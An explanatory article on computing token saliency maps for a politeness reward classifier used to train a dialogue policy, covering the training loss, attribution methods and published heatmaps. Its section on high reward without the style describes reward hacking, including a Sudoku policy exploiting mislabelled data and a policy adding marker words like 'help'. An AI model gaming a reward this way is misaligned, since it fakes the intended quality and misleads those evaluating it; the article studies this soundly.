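# Saliency maps of a learned style reward: which tokens earn the reward, and whether it tracks real style

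## A style classifier as the reward for a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers can train it to write in a particular style by rewarding it for text that has the style. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* and the number it earns for each response the *reward*. Training uses far too many responses for people to score, so a second model usually scores them. Any network that gives each response a single score for this purpose is a *reward model*. The largest reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. A *reward classifier* is a simpler kind that learns to recognize a style, such as politeness, from labelled text. A *saliency map* of a reward classifier gives each token in a response a number for how important it is to the score. Researchers compute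 these maps to find out which tokens earn the reward.

Polite-RL is a small, complete example of training a policy on a style reward. In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) wanted a program that replies politely to lines of film dialogue, but no one had a collection of film lines paired with politer versions. They had film scripts and a separate set of web forum requests that people had rated for politeness. In Polite-RL, the classifier learns politeness from the forum requests and scores replies to the film dialogue.

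### From forum requests to film dialogue

The requests come from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, described in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). The researchers collected them from messages between Wikipedia editors and from comments on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Each request has exactly two sentences, and the second ends with a question mark. Five annotators rated each request with a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. The researchers put the annotators' scores on a common scale and averaged the five scores for each request.

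Among the Wikipedia requests, all five annotators leaned the same way on 51% of the most polite quarter and 62% of the least polite quarter, but on less than a tenth of those in between. The researchers therefore labeled the top quarter polite and the bottom quarter impolite, and left out the rest. Each class had 1,089 requests from Wikipedia and 1,651 from Stack Exchange. Niu and Bansal trained their reward classifier on all 5,480.

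The classifier first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a vector of 300 numbers that represents the token. A two-way LSTM (long short-term memory, a network that carries a running summary along a sequence) then processes these vectors in both directions, so that each position has a vector that depends on the words on both sides. Convolution filters then slide along the sentence. Each filter is a small set of weights that covers a few neighbouring positions at a time and scores how well they match its pattern. Max-pooling keeps only the largest score from each filter, which turns a sentence of any length into a list of fixed length. A last layer combines the list into two *logits*, the raw scores for "polite" and "rude", and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "polite" is the reward.

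Max-pooling discards where in the sentence a filter matched best, so a single phrase can set the filter's output wherever it appears. Information about word order over longer distances has to come through the LSTM, which Niu and Bansal added for that reason. The classifier they extended, from *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (Aubakirova and Bansal, 2016), applied its filters directly to the word vectors, in windows of three, four and five words.

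To test the design, Niu and Bansal trained a version on Wikipedia requests alone. It labelled 85.0% of held-out Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier classifier had reached 85.8% and 66.4%, so the LSTM improved accuracy on the unfamiliar forum and slightly reduced it on Wikipedia. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that people who rated the same kinds of requests afresh matched the original class 86.7% of the time for Wikipedia and 80.9% for Stack Exchange. The classifier is therefore close to human accuracy on Wikipedia but about eleven points below it on Stack Exchange.

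Film dialogue is even further from the training data. Most film lines are not requests, and they carry no politeness labels, so Niu and Bansal drew lines at random and looked at the scores. Many scores make sense. A line that thanks a "ma'am" and asks "may i ask what this is regarding?" got 0.91, and one about "your stupid friends" got 0.05. But the neutral line "they were in a car accident" got 0.10. The training data may be part of the reason, since it left out the middle half of the ratings, so the classifier had no neutral sentences to learn from. The classifier also scores a reply without the conversation that led to it.

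### The training loss

The policy starts as an ordinary dialogue model, trained without the reward. One network encodes the conversation so far, and another generates the reply token by token. The training data are 245,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability the policy assigns to the script's third turn, given the first two.

Polite-RL adds a second term. For each conversation $x$, the training program samples a reply from the policy and feeds it to the classifier, which returns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. Write $y^*$ for the script's reply and $y^s$ for the sampled one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

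$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x) \;+\; 2.0 \times \Big[-(R-0.5)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

The first sum keeps the policy close to the way film characters talk. The second makes a sampled reply more likely if its reward is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below. Niu and Bansal chose the weight of 2.0 through what they call light tuning. Since $R - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplying it by 2.0 never gives a sampled token more weight than a token of the script's own reply.

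The 0.5 is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward to make training less noisy. Niu and Bansal chose it because the corpus has as many polite requests as rude ones. Without it, training would push up the probability of every sampled reply, though less for rude ones. Subtracting a constant does not change the average direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one and the constant's effects on the updates therefore average to zero.

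### The same credit for every token

Suppose the policy samples "thank you, i left it in the car" and the classifier scores it 0.9. The factor is 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the reward term is −0.8 times the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Training therefore raises the log-probabilities of "left", "the" and "car" with the same weight as that of "thank", 0.8.

Now suppose it samples "sorry, get out of my car", with a reward of 0.2. The factor is 2.0 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, so the update pushes down the probability of every token with weight 0.6, including "sorry", which is probably the only polite word in the reply.

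Tokens that receive equal credit can still move by different amounts. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.99, the weight of 0.8 becomes a push of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 on the policy's raw score for that token. At a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This difference depends on the probability the policy gave each token, not on which words the classifier responded to.

Over many thousands of replies, training partly separates the words that raise the score from those that don't. "Thank" appears mostly in replies that score above 0.5, so most updates make it more likely. "Car" appears in replies on both sides of 0.5, so its updates roughly cancel. The policy therefore learns to say "thank you", but it would learn any other word that raises the classifier's score just as readily, regardless of why the word raises it.

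Newer training methods have largely kept this property. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers have used on much larger language models, samples several responses to one prompt and replaces the constant 0.5 with the group's average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end of a response, every token receives the same credit, including filler. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats such whole-response signals as the default for language models. The main exception is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate credit token by token. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes that credit as finer but approximate. The critic's estimate does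 not come from examining how the reward model arrived at its score.

A more direct method takes the information from the reward model itself. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes how a reward model's score would change with small changes to each token's embedding, and uses the result to give some tokens more than the average credit and others less. Policies trained this way had higher mean scores than those trained with GRPO in all four settings. Saliency maps can be made from the same derivatives. Polite-RL doesn't use them in training, so anyone who wants to know which words earned a reward of 0.9 has to compute them from the classifier.

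### Politeness and its markers

Knowing which words earned the reward is useful only if we have some idea of which words should earn it. For politeness, we can use the standard linguistic theory, from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It is based on *face*, the public self-image that people try to protect in conversation. Positive face is the wish for other people's appreciation, and negative face is the wish to be free of imposition. A request threatens negative face because it asks someone to do something. Polite speakers soften the threat, for example by apologising or by phrasing the request so that the other person can easily refuse. They may also attend to positive face with thanks or a compliment.

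Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used word lists and grammatical analysis to detect these strategies by computer, and compared the results with the annotators' ratings of the Wikipedia requests. A random sample of requests would have a mean score of 0, with 25% in the most polite quarter.

| Strategy | Example | Mean politeness | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | +0.87 | 78% |
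| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | +0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" within the sentence | "Could you please say more" | +0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you" | +0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | +0.36 | 53% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can/Will you" | +0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

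The word "please" appears twice, with opposite signs. Inside a sentence it tends to come with an indirect request such as "could you please". At the start it usually introduces a command, and the researchers suggest that this can make the politeness seem insincere. Spoken English gives another reason not to equate the word with politeness. In *The Magic Word?*, Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2025) studied about 17 hours of video of everyday conversation and found "please" in only 7% of 1,060 attempted requests. People used it mostly when the other person had already shown reluctance or was busy with something else.

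A *surface marker* is a word or format that often goes with a style but can be present without it, such as "sir" in an insult. A reply is actually polite if it does what the strategies are for in its conversation, such as showing appreciation or leaving the other person a way out. In practice, we can test this by asking people who know the context whether the reply is polite. The patterns in the table are imperfect markers too. Even among requests that expressed gratitude, 22% fell outside the most polite quarter.

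High accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier has learned more than a list of words. Aubakirova and Bansal tested a model that uses only the words in a request and ignores their order, so it could not distinguish a "please" in one position from a "please" in another. It still classified 80.9% of Wikipedia requests correctly, about four points below the Polite-RL classifier.

Some of the words on such a list may have no connection with politeness. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, asked people to highlight the words that made a text seem polite, and compared them with the words that mattered most to a classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier's top words for politeness included "scenes", which people had not marked. In follow-up work, Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022), in *StyLEx*, reported many such topic words in the politeness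 corpus. They also trained a classifier to attend to the words that people highlight, but this led it to label "please put them all back are you on dsl" polite because of "please", although the annotators had rated the request on the impolite side.

### High reward without the style

A classifier that relies on markers may do little harm when it only sorts requests that people wrote. But when it supplies the reward, training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, and the policy's replies drift away from the texts used to measure the classifier's accuracy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high reward without having the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

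*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces what it calls reward gaming to three sources: systematic mistakes by annotators, accidental correlations in the training data, and kinds of text that the data do not cover. The researchers demonstrated the first with Sudoku puzzles, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier on a million examples to tell valid grids from invalid ones, but deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. No other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. When the researchers used it as a reward, the policy's average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of its grids ended in 7. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid at any point in training, compared with 74.7% for a model trained only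 to imitate the examples, including the mislabelled ones.

The Sudoku setup is artificial, and Polite-RL's maximum-likelihood term pushes the policy to stay near ordinary dialogue. But Pang and colleagues also penalized moving away from the starting model, and the Sudoku policy still failed. Polite-RL also showed a mild version of the problem during development. Niu and Bansal got worse responses with a different baseline, which rewarded a sampled reply only if it was more polite than the policy's own most likely reply. They suspected that this baseline drives the policy toward a few generic, very polite phrases. With a constant baseline of 0.5, the trained policy did well, and human raters found it more polite than the original dialogue model.

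The ratings and the reward don't show what the classifier responds to. Two of the film lines that Niu and Bansal sampled contain the words "excuse me". "Oh, well, excuse me all to hell" got 0.02 and is plainly rude, while "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" got 0.03 and sounds civil enough. The words "to hell" may have lowered the first score and something unrelated the second. Or "excuse me" may lower the score of any line that contains it, in which case the classifier was right about the first line by luck. Deciding between these explanations requires finding out which tokens drive the score, and then whether those tokens express the line's politeness or rudeness or merely tend to occur alongside it. The same two questions apply to any learned style reward.

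## Computing the map, from one score to one number per token

The standard way to find out which tokens drive a classifier's score comes from image recognition, where researchers wanted to know which pixels led a network to its label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with the simple case where a class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a large weight, positive or negative, marks an important pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but it behaves almost like one for images very close to the one in question. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels.

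Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives when a network trains, finds the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. The brightest pixels in the resulting map are those where a small change would move the score most.

For text, the derivative has to be taken with respect to a token's embedding, which is a vector of ordinary numbers, because the token's index in the vocabulary is only a label with no values between one index and the next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the image method to sentiment classifiers this way. They drew a grid with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, and coloured each cell by the absolute value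 of the derivative. Aubakirova and Bansal used the same display for politeness, and Niu and Bansal used it for replies that the policy sampled during Polite-RL training. The viewer has to judge by eye how bright a row is overall, and getting one number per token requires reducing each row to a single value.

For a token $i$ with embedding $e_i$, write $g_i$ for the derivative of the score $S$ with respect to $e_i$. It is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and it predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$ to the embedding:

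$$S(e_i + \delta) \approx S(e_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If one entry of $g_i$ is 2, raising that dimension by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. This is a first-order estimate because it ignores curvature in the score.

### Which score to differentiate

The Polite-RL classifier has several numbers that could serve as $S$. Write $z_{polite}$ and $z_{rude}$ for its two logits. Only their difference matters for the probability $p$ of "polite":

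$$p = \frac{e^{z_{polite}}}{e^{z_{polite}} + e^{z_{rude}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = z_{polite} - z_{rude}$$

The difference $d$ is also the *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It is 0 when the classifier assigns both labels equal probability, positive when it assigns "polite" the higher probability, and negative when it assigns "rude" the higher probability.

Since the reward is $p$, differentiating $p$ looks like the obvious choice. The chain rule gives

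$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1+e^{-d})^2}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial e_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial e_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. When a classifier is nearly certain, all the derivatives of its probability therefore shrink towards zero, including those for the words that made it certain, an effect called *saturation*.

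Among the film lines that Niu and Bansal sampled, one with the words "well, thanks" and "i appreciate that" scored 0.99, and one that thanks a "ma'am" scored 0.91. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 for the first line and 0.0819 for the second. If the word of thanks had the same effect on the log-odds in both lines, it would look about eight times as bright in the second. Brightness is therefore not comparable between maps of $p$ for different responses.

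Every token in a response has the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that, for classifiers with a single logit, switching between the logit and the probability made little difference to how well plain gradients picked out the important tokens, as the formula predicts.

Using $z_{polite}$ alone avoids saturation at the output. Simonyan and colleagues used such unnormalised class scores when they generated images that a network would place in a given class, because an image can reach a high probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Their reason doesn't apply to a politeness reward, because sounding less rude is a valid way to earn it.

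A map of a single logit can also highlight tokens that don't affect the reward. Suppose a question mark raises both logits by 5. The difference between them, and so the reward, stays the same, but a map of $z_{polite}$ would show the question mark as very important. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows more generally that adding any function of the input to all the logits leaves a classifier's probabilities and loss unchanged but can alter the logit gradients arbitrarily. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives cases where two models behave identically around an input but have very different logit maps. Ordinary training may not produce such extreme cases, and the 2020 paper notes that input gradients are highly structured in practice.

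The difference $d$ has neither problem. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and no factor shrinks the derivative when the classifier is confident. The same idea works for language models that choose between two answers. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) differentiates the model's output for one next token minus its output for an alternative. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. A reward model with a single output needs no subtraction, since its score already serves as $d$.

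Older maps often differentiate the training loss instead of the score. Li and colleagues define saliency by the class score, but their heatmaps plot the derivative of the loss. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so the map becomes fainter the better the classifier does. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, also differentiated a loss, but they computed it with the opposite of the label the network had predicted. They chose that label because it produces the greatest loss. It also keeps the derivative large when the network is confident.

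The table gives the size of the number that multiplies the derivative of $d$ in each case.

| Quantity to differentiate | Factor | $p = 0.02$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0196 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Loss with the label "polite" | $1-p$ | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Loss with the label "rude" | $p$ | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Using the log-odds removes only the saturation at the output. The gates inside an LSTM can also saturate, which makes the derivative small whichever output we choose. Nguyen and colleagues cite such fading gradients as a reason to prefer integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

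### Running the classifier and taking the derivative

The next step is to run the classifier on the response exactly as the policy sampled it, split into tokens by the classifier's own tokenizer, since the policy may use a different vocabulary. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, must be off, or the map would change from run to run.

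One backward pass then gives a derivative for each position in the response. If "sorry" occurs twice, both occurrences use the same embedding, but their derivatives usually differ because the surrounding words do. Differentiating with respect to the shared embedding table would give only the sum of the two derivatives.

If the backward pass stopped after the LSTM in the Polite-RL classifier, a derivative would no longer belong to a single word, because the vectors there already mix each word with its neighbours. *GRAIL* (2026), a training method that weights the tokens of a model's reasoning by their influence on its final answer, differentiates at the input embeddings for a related reason. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, an early reasoning token affects the answer only through the attention layers, where tokens exchange information, so the backward pass has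 to go through those layers to reach it.

### Reducing each vector to one number

The Polite-RL classifier has 300 embedding dimensions, so each token has 300 derivatives. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) notes that single dimensions have no clear meaning, which makes 300 separate saliency values hard to interpret. Several methods can combine them into one number per token, but these methods can disagree even in a very small case.

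An invented classifier has two embedding dimensions and one logit, with weights (2, −1). The response has three tokens: "thanks" with the embedding (1.5, 0), "the" with (0, 0), and "idiot" with (−1, 1). The classifier takes the dot product of each embedding with the weights and sums the results. "Thanks" contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, "the" contributes 0, and "idiot" contributes 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, so the logit is 0 and the reward is 0.5.

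The derivative of this logit with respect to each token's embedding is (2, −1), because the same small change to any embedding has the same effect on the sum. The table shows how the common reductions turn this derivative into one number per token.

| Reduction | Formula | "thanks" | "the" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert g_{ik} \rvert$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$ | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
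| Mean | average of $g_{ik}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | $\sum_k g_{ik} e_{ik}$ | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Norm of the products | $\sqrt{\sum_k (g_{ik} e_{ik})^2}$ | 3 | 0 | 2.24 |

The first two rows are *derivative saliency*, which measures how sensitive the score is to a change at each position. To first order, the L2 norm is the most the score can rise when the embedding moves one unit, and the L1 norm is the most it can rise when every dimension can move up or down by one unit. In the example, these numbers are correct but not very helpful, because the score is equally sensitive at all three positions even though one word raised it, one lowered it and one did nothing.

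The mean has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the arbitrary sign of each embedding dimension. If we reverse the sign of the second dimension in every embedding and in the weights, the classifier gives exactly the same scores, but the derivative becomes (2, 1) and its mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5. This makes the mean hard to interpret, and Bastings and colleagues found that it did poorly in their tests of which reduction works best.

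*Gradient times input* recovers the contributions exactly because this classifier is a weighted sum. Denil and colleagues derived the method by representing each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the word's embedding. The derivative of the score with respect to that 1 is the dot product $g_i \cdot e_i$, which estimates the effect of having slightly more or less of the word.

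Denil and colleagues applied the same formula to whole sentences and used it to shorten film reviews. When they kept at most a fifth of each review's sentences, a separate, simpler classifier still identified the sentiment of 82.8% of the reviews, compared with 83.0% for full reviews and 73.2% for randomly chosen sentences. The formula clearly finds sentences that carry sentiment, but the result is weaker evidence that those sentences drove the original network's decision, because the experiment did not measure that.

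The last row of the table is the measure in *GRAIL*. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding in each dimension, then takes the L2 norm of the products. "The" gets 0, as it should, but "idiot" gets a positive number.

### What the sign adds

Norms are never negative, so a map made with them doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the reward. If "idiot" is bright in a reply with a reward of 0.5, the word could be lowering the reward or, if something has gone badly wrong in training, raising it. The viewer will probably assume that it lowers the reward, because that makes sense, but a map that depends on such guesses can't help to find a faulty reward.

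Gradient times input keeps the sign unless someone takes the absolute value afterwards. Denil and colleagues ranked by the absolute value, and the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes it in its formula, so a map called "gradient times input" may or may not be signed.

The sign also depends on where zero lies in the embedding space. Suppose we add 1 to the first dimension of every embedding in the example and subtract 2 from the logit for each token to compensate. The new classifier gives each response the same score as before. The derivative is still (2, −1), so derivative saliency doesn't change, but gradient times input goes from 3, 0 and −3 to 5, 2 and −1, and the neutral word "the" now seems to raise the score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed this with two networks that recognize handwritten digits. One received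 pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both gave the same output for each image. Their plain gradient maps matched, but their gradient-times-input maps differed.

One remedy is to compare a token with other tokens instead of with the zero vector. The token-credit method of Hu and colleagues starts with a candidate token's embedding and subtracts the policy's probability-weighted average embedding at that position. It then takes the dot product of this difference with the derivative. A positive result means the candidate should earn more than the policy's typical choice there. Any shift applied equally to all embeddings cancels in the subtraction.

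### Small changes and missing words

The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, and removing the word is a large change. So a value of 3 for "thanks" doesn't in general mean that the score would be 3 lower without the word, although it does in the example. A tiny change to the embedding of "thanks" leads to a nearby point that usually doesn't correspond to any word.

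With max-pooling, the invented classifier's logit is the largest of the three dot products instead of their sum. The logit is now 3, all of it from "thanks". Simonyan and colleagues explain that the derivative passes through a max-pooling layer only to the largest input. "Thanks" therefore keeps its derivative of (2, −1) and L1 saliency of 3, while "the" and "idiot" both get 0. The zero for "idiot" is correct, because the insult doesn't affect this classifier's logit as long as "thanks" is present.

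If we add a fourth token, "appreciate", with the embedding (1.4, 0), its dot product is 2.8. That is just below the 3 for "thanks", so "appreciate" gets a score of 0. Gradient times input for "thanks" is still 3. But if we delete "thanks", the logit comes from "appreciate" instead and only falls from 3 to 2.8. The map overstates this drop fifteenfold and doesn't show that "appreciate" can replace "thanks".

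The Polite-RL classifier is less extreme because it has many filters, each with its own winning position, and the LSTM spreads the derivative from a winning position to the words around it. But a polite phrase that narrowly loses in every filter can still look unimportant.

Li and colleagues found a gap between sensitivity and influence in the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, correctly labelled it very negative, but its saliency map emphasized only the second clause. When they gave the network "though the plot is interesting" alone, it predicted positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have decided the label for the full sentence, even though its words were faint on the map. Li and colleagues suggest that first-order derivatives may be too rough for such strongly nonlinear cases.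 Deleting or replacing words and running the classifier again measures the effect directly, but each edit requires an extra run.

### Word pieces, scaling and colour

The Polite-RL classifier takes whole words as input. Newer classifiers often split a rare word into pieces, so a map for human readers has to combine the pieces' scores into one score for the word. For gradient times input, the natural rule is to add the scores, because first-order effects add. If "un" scores −2.5 and "appreciative" scores 1, "unappreciative" scores −1.5.

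Norms have no equally obvious rule for combining the pieces of a word. Suppose a long word has four pieces with a saliency of 1 each, and a short word has one piece with a saliency of 3. The long word ranks first if we add the pieces (4 to 3), but the short word ranks first if we take the largest piece (3 to 1). Anyone publishing a map should state which rule they used.

The next step is to scale the numbers. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) divides each word's L1 norm by the total for the sentence, so the values add up to one. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. It divides each token's absolute attribution by the total for its step, then distributes the step's reward in proportion to these shares.

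Shares cancel the factor $p(1-p)$, which appears in both the numerator and the total, but they also discard the overall size of the derivatives. As a result, a response whose derivatives are all small gets a map as bright as any other, and words in short responses look more important than words in long ones. Differentiating the log-odds and using one fixed colour scale for all the maps is a better way to compare brightness across responses.

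*Grad2Reward* (2026) instead normalizes with the softmax function. It computes gradient times embedding for the log-probability of a decision made by a language model that judges responses, then applies softmax to the results. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each value before dividing by the total, so its output depends on the scale of its input. It turns 3, 0 and −3 into shares of 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Multiplying the same values by 0.0099, the saturation factor at a probability of 0.99, changes the shares to 34%, 33% and 32%. Softmax also turns a strongly negative value into a small positive share. This may be acceptable for dividing up a reward, but in a map it would make a harmful word look unimportant.

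An unsigned map needs a single hue that runs from pale to strong, while a signed map needs two hues, such as red and blue, that meet at a neutral colour representing exactly zero. If the program instead stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, a word with no effect can appear red or blue.

The whole procedure is short:

```
tokens = split response with the classifier's tokenizer
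E = embedding of each token             # one row per position
z_polite, z_rude = classifier(E)        # weights fixed, dropout off
d = z_polite - z_rude                   # log-odds of "polite"
G = derivative of d with respect to E   # one backward pass

for each position i:
    sensitivity[i] = sqrt(sum(G[i] * G[i]))  # derivative saliency, L2
    signed[i]      = sum(G[i] * E[i])        # gradient times input

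merge word pieces                       # add up the signed values
colour signed values around zero, on one scale for all responses
```

### A signed map of a large language model

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) made signed maps of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from 2024. They gave it a short description of a patient and asked it to rate the risk of diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW. Since a model can write the same answer in several ways, they added up the probabilities of "HIGH", "High", "high" and so on, and did the same for LOW. They then differentiated the log-odds of the two answers. The same method would work for a language model that judges whether a reply is polite or rude.

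Liu and colleagues used the model's internal vector for each token at three layers, instead of the embeddings, and took its dot product with the derivative. On a colour scale centred at zero, positive values mark tokens that push towards HIGH and negative values mark tokens that push towards LOW. For one patient, the influential tokens at the first layer included "glucose", "pregnancies" and "148", the patient's glucose level. They then added a sentence to the prompt stating that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. In the new map, several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", had shifted from HIGH towards LOW, a direction that a map of absolute values could not have shown.

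At the last layer, the maps were almost blank because after that layer the model predicts its answer from the vector at the final position alone. The derivatives for all earlier tokens are therefore zero. The patient's glucose level still affected the answer, but its influence had already passed to the final position.

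## What the politeness heatmaps showed

Two papers have published derivative saliency maps of politeness classifiers. In 2016, Aubakirova and Bansal mapped nine requests from the politeness corpus. In 2018, Niu and Bansal mapped three replies that the policy sampled during Polite-RL training. Both papers plot absolute values, so a bright word could be raising or lowering the score.

### Nine Wikipedia requests

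Aubakirova and Bansal differentiated the classifier's output for the correct label. The nine requests come from the training and development data, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. The table lists what the researchers saw in each map.

| Brightest | Fainter |
|---|---|
| "help" | "please", "could you" |
| "why would you", then "somebody" | |
| "thanks for" | "hey" |
| "great" | the question mark |
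| question marks at the start | |
| "why" and punctuation | "really", "successful", "I" |
| "thanks for" | "can you please" |
| "hi" | "can you please tell me", "very nice" |
| "missing something" | "am I" |

The result for "thanks for" has the most support from other evidence. When Aubakirova and Bansal looked at which requests most strongly activated each part of the network, they found a group containing "thanks for". They also plotted the embeddings of selected words before and after training, and after training "thanks" was clearly separate from the rest. Human raters scored requests that express gratitude as more polite than those using any other strategy. So the classifier probably responds to thanks, which are usually polite.

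The map with the bright "hi" has weaker support than the paper suggests. Aubakirova and Bansal write that it matches the human ratings, citing scores of 0.87 for greetings and 0.49 for "please". But in the table by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 0.87 is the score for gratitude. Greetings score 0.43, slightly below "please" within a sentence. Even a real match would be hard to interpret, because a strategy's score is an average over many requests, while a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a single request.

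Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that Wikipedia administrators use "why would you" to question other editors. That may be true, but the map shows only that the score is sensitive to those three words. It contains no information about who wrote the request.

People can misread a saliency map when they judge it by eye. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences coloured with random saliency values and asked how important a given word had been to the model. People gave higher ratings when the sentence had strong sentiment and lower ratings when the word was short, although the colours already showed the word's importance. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the colouring of neighbouring words also changes the ratings.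 A reader may therefore interpret a highlighted phrase such as "why would you" differently from three separate highlighted words. Printing the saliency values next to the map makes these errors easier to catch.

### Why "help" might outweigh "please"

In the most surprising of the nine maps, "help" is much brighter than "please" and "could you". Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that asking for help reduces the social distance between two editors, which would mean "help" contributes to the request's politeness. But "help" is not one of the 20 strategies that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues measured, and there are other explanations.

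One is that "help" appears in many polite requests. For a separate system, Niu and Bansal collected the most frequent sentences from the polite requests in the corpus. Their list includes "can you help?" and "could you help please?". It covers both Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, so "help" is probably not peculiar to Wikipedia. The list doesn't show how often the word appears in impolite requests, so we can't use it to judge how well "help" predicts the label.

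The same list shows how a phrase can become associated with politeness by accident. Niu and Bansal had to remove "what have you tried?" and "what do you think?", which were frequent in polite requests but not especially polite themselves. Each request has two sentences and a single label, so a neutral sentence is labeled "polite" whenever the other sentence makes the request polite. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to score the neutral sentence as polite.

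The association could also come from the writer's situation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that on Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site, people who had asked a question wrote more polite comments than those who responded to it. They attribute this to the asker's dependence on other people. Askers need help, so the word "help" may indicate who is writing rather than how polite they are. A policy that learned to add "help" to its replies would then earn reward without becoming more polite.

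The faint "please" is easier to explain, because the word's effect on perceived politeness depends on its position in the request. Aljanaideh, Fosler-Lussier and de Marneffe (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings for Enriching Linguistic Analyses on Politeness*, grouped occurrences of words by context and found that "please" also has recognizable impolite uses. A good classifier should therefore rely more on the words around "please" than on "please" itself. But the map would look the same if the classifier had learned to rely on "help" for a bad reason.

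### Testing the findings as features

Aubakirova and Bansal also tested some of their findings numerically. Their analysis of the network's activations had found two groups that were not among the known strategies. One was indefinite pronouns, such as "somebody" and "something", and the other was emphatic punctuation, as in "helllo?????". Requests with such punctuation had a mean politeness of −0.71, lower than the mean for any of the 20 original strategies.

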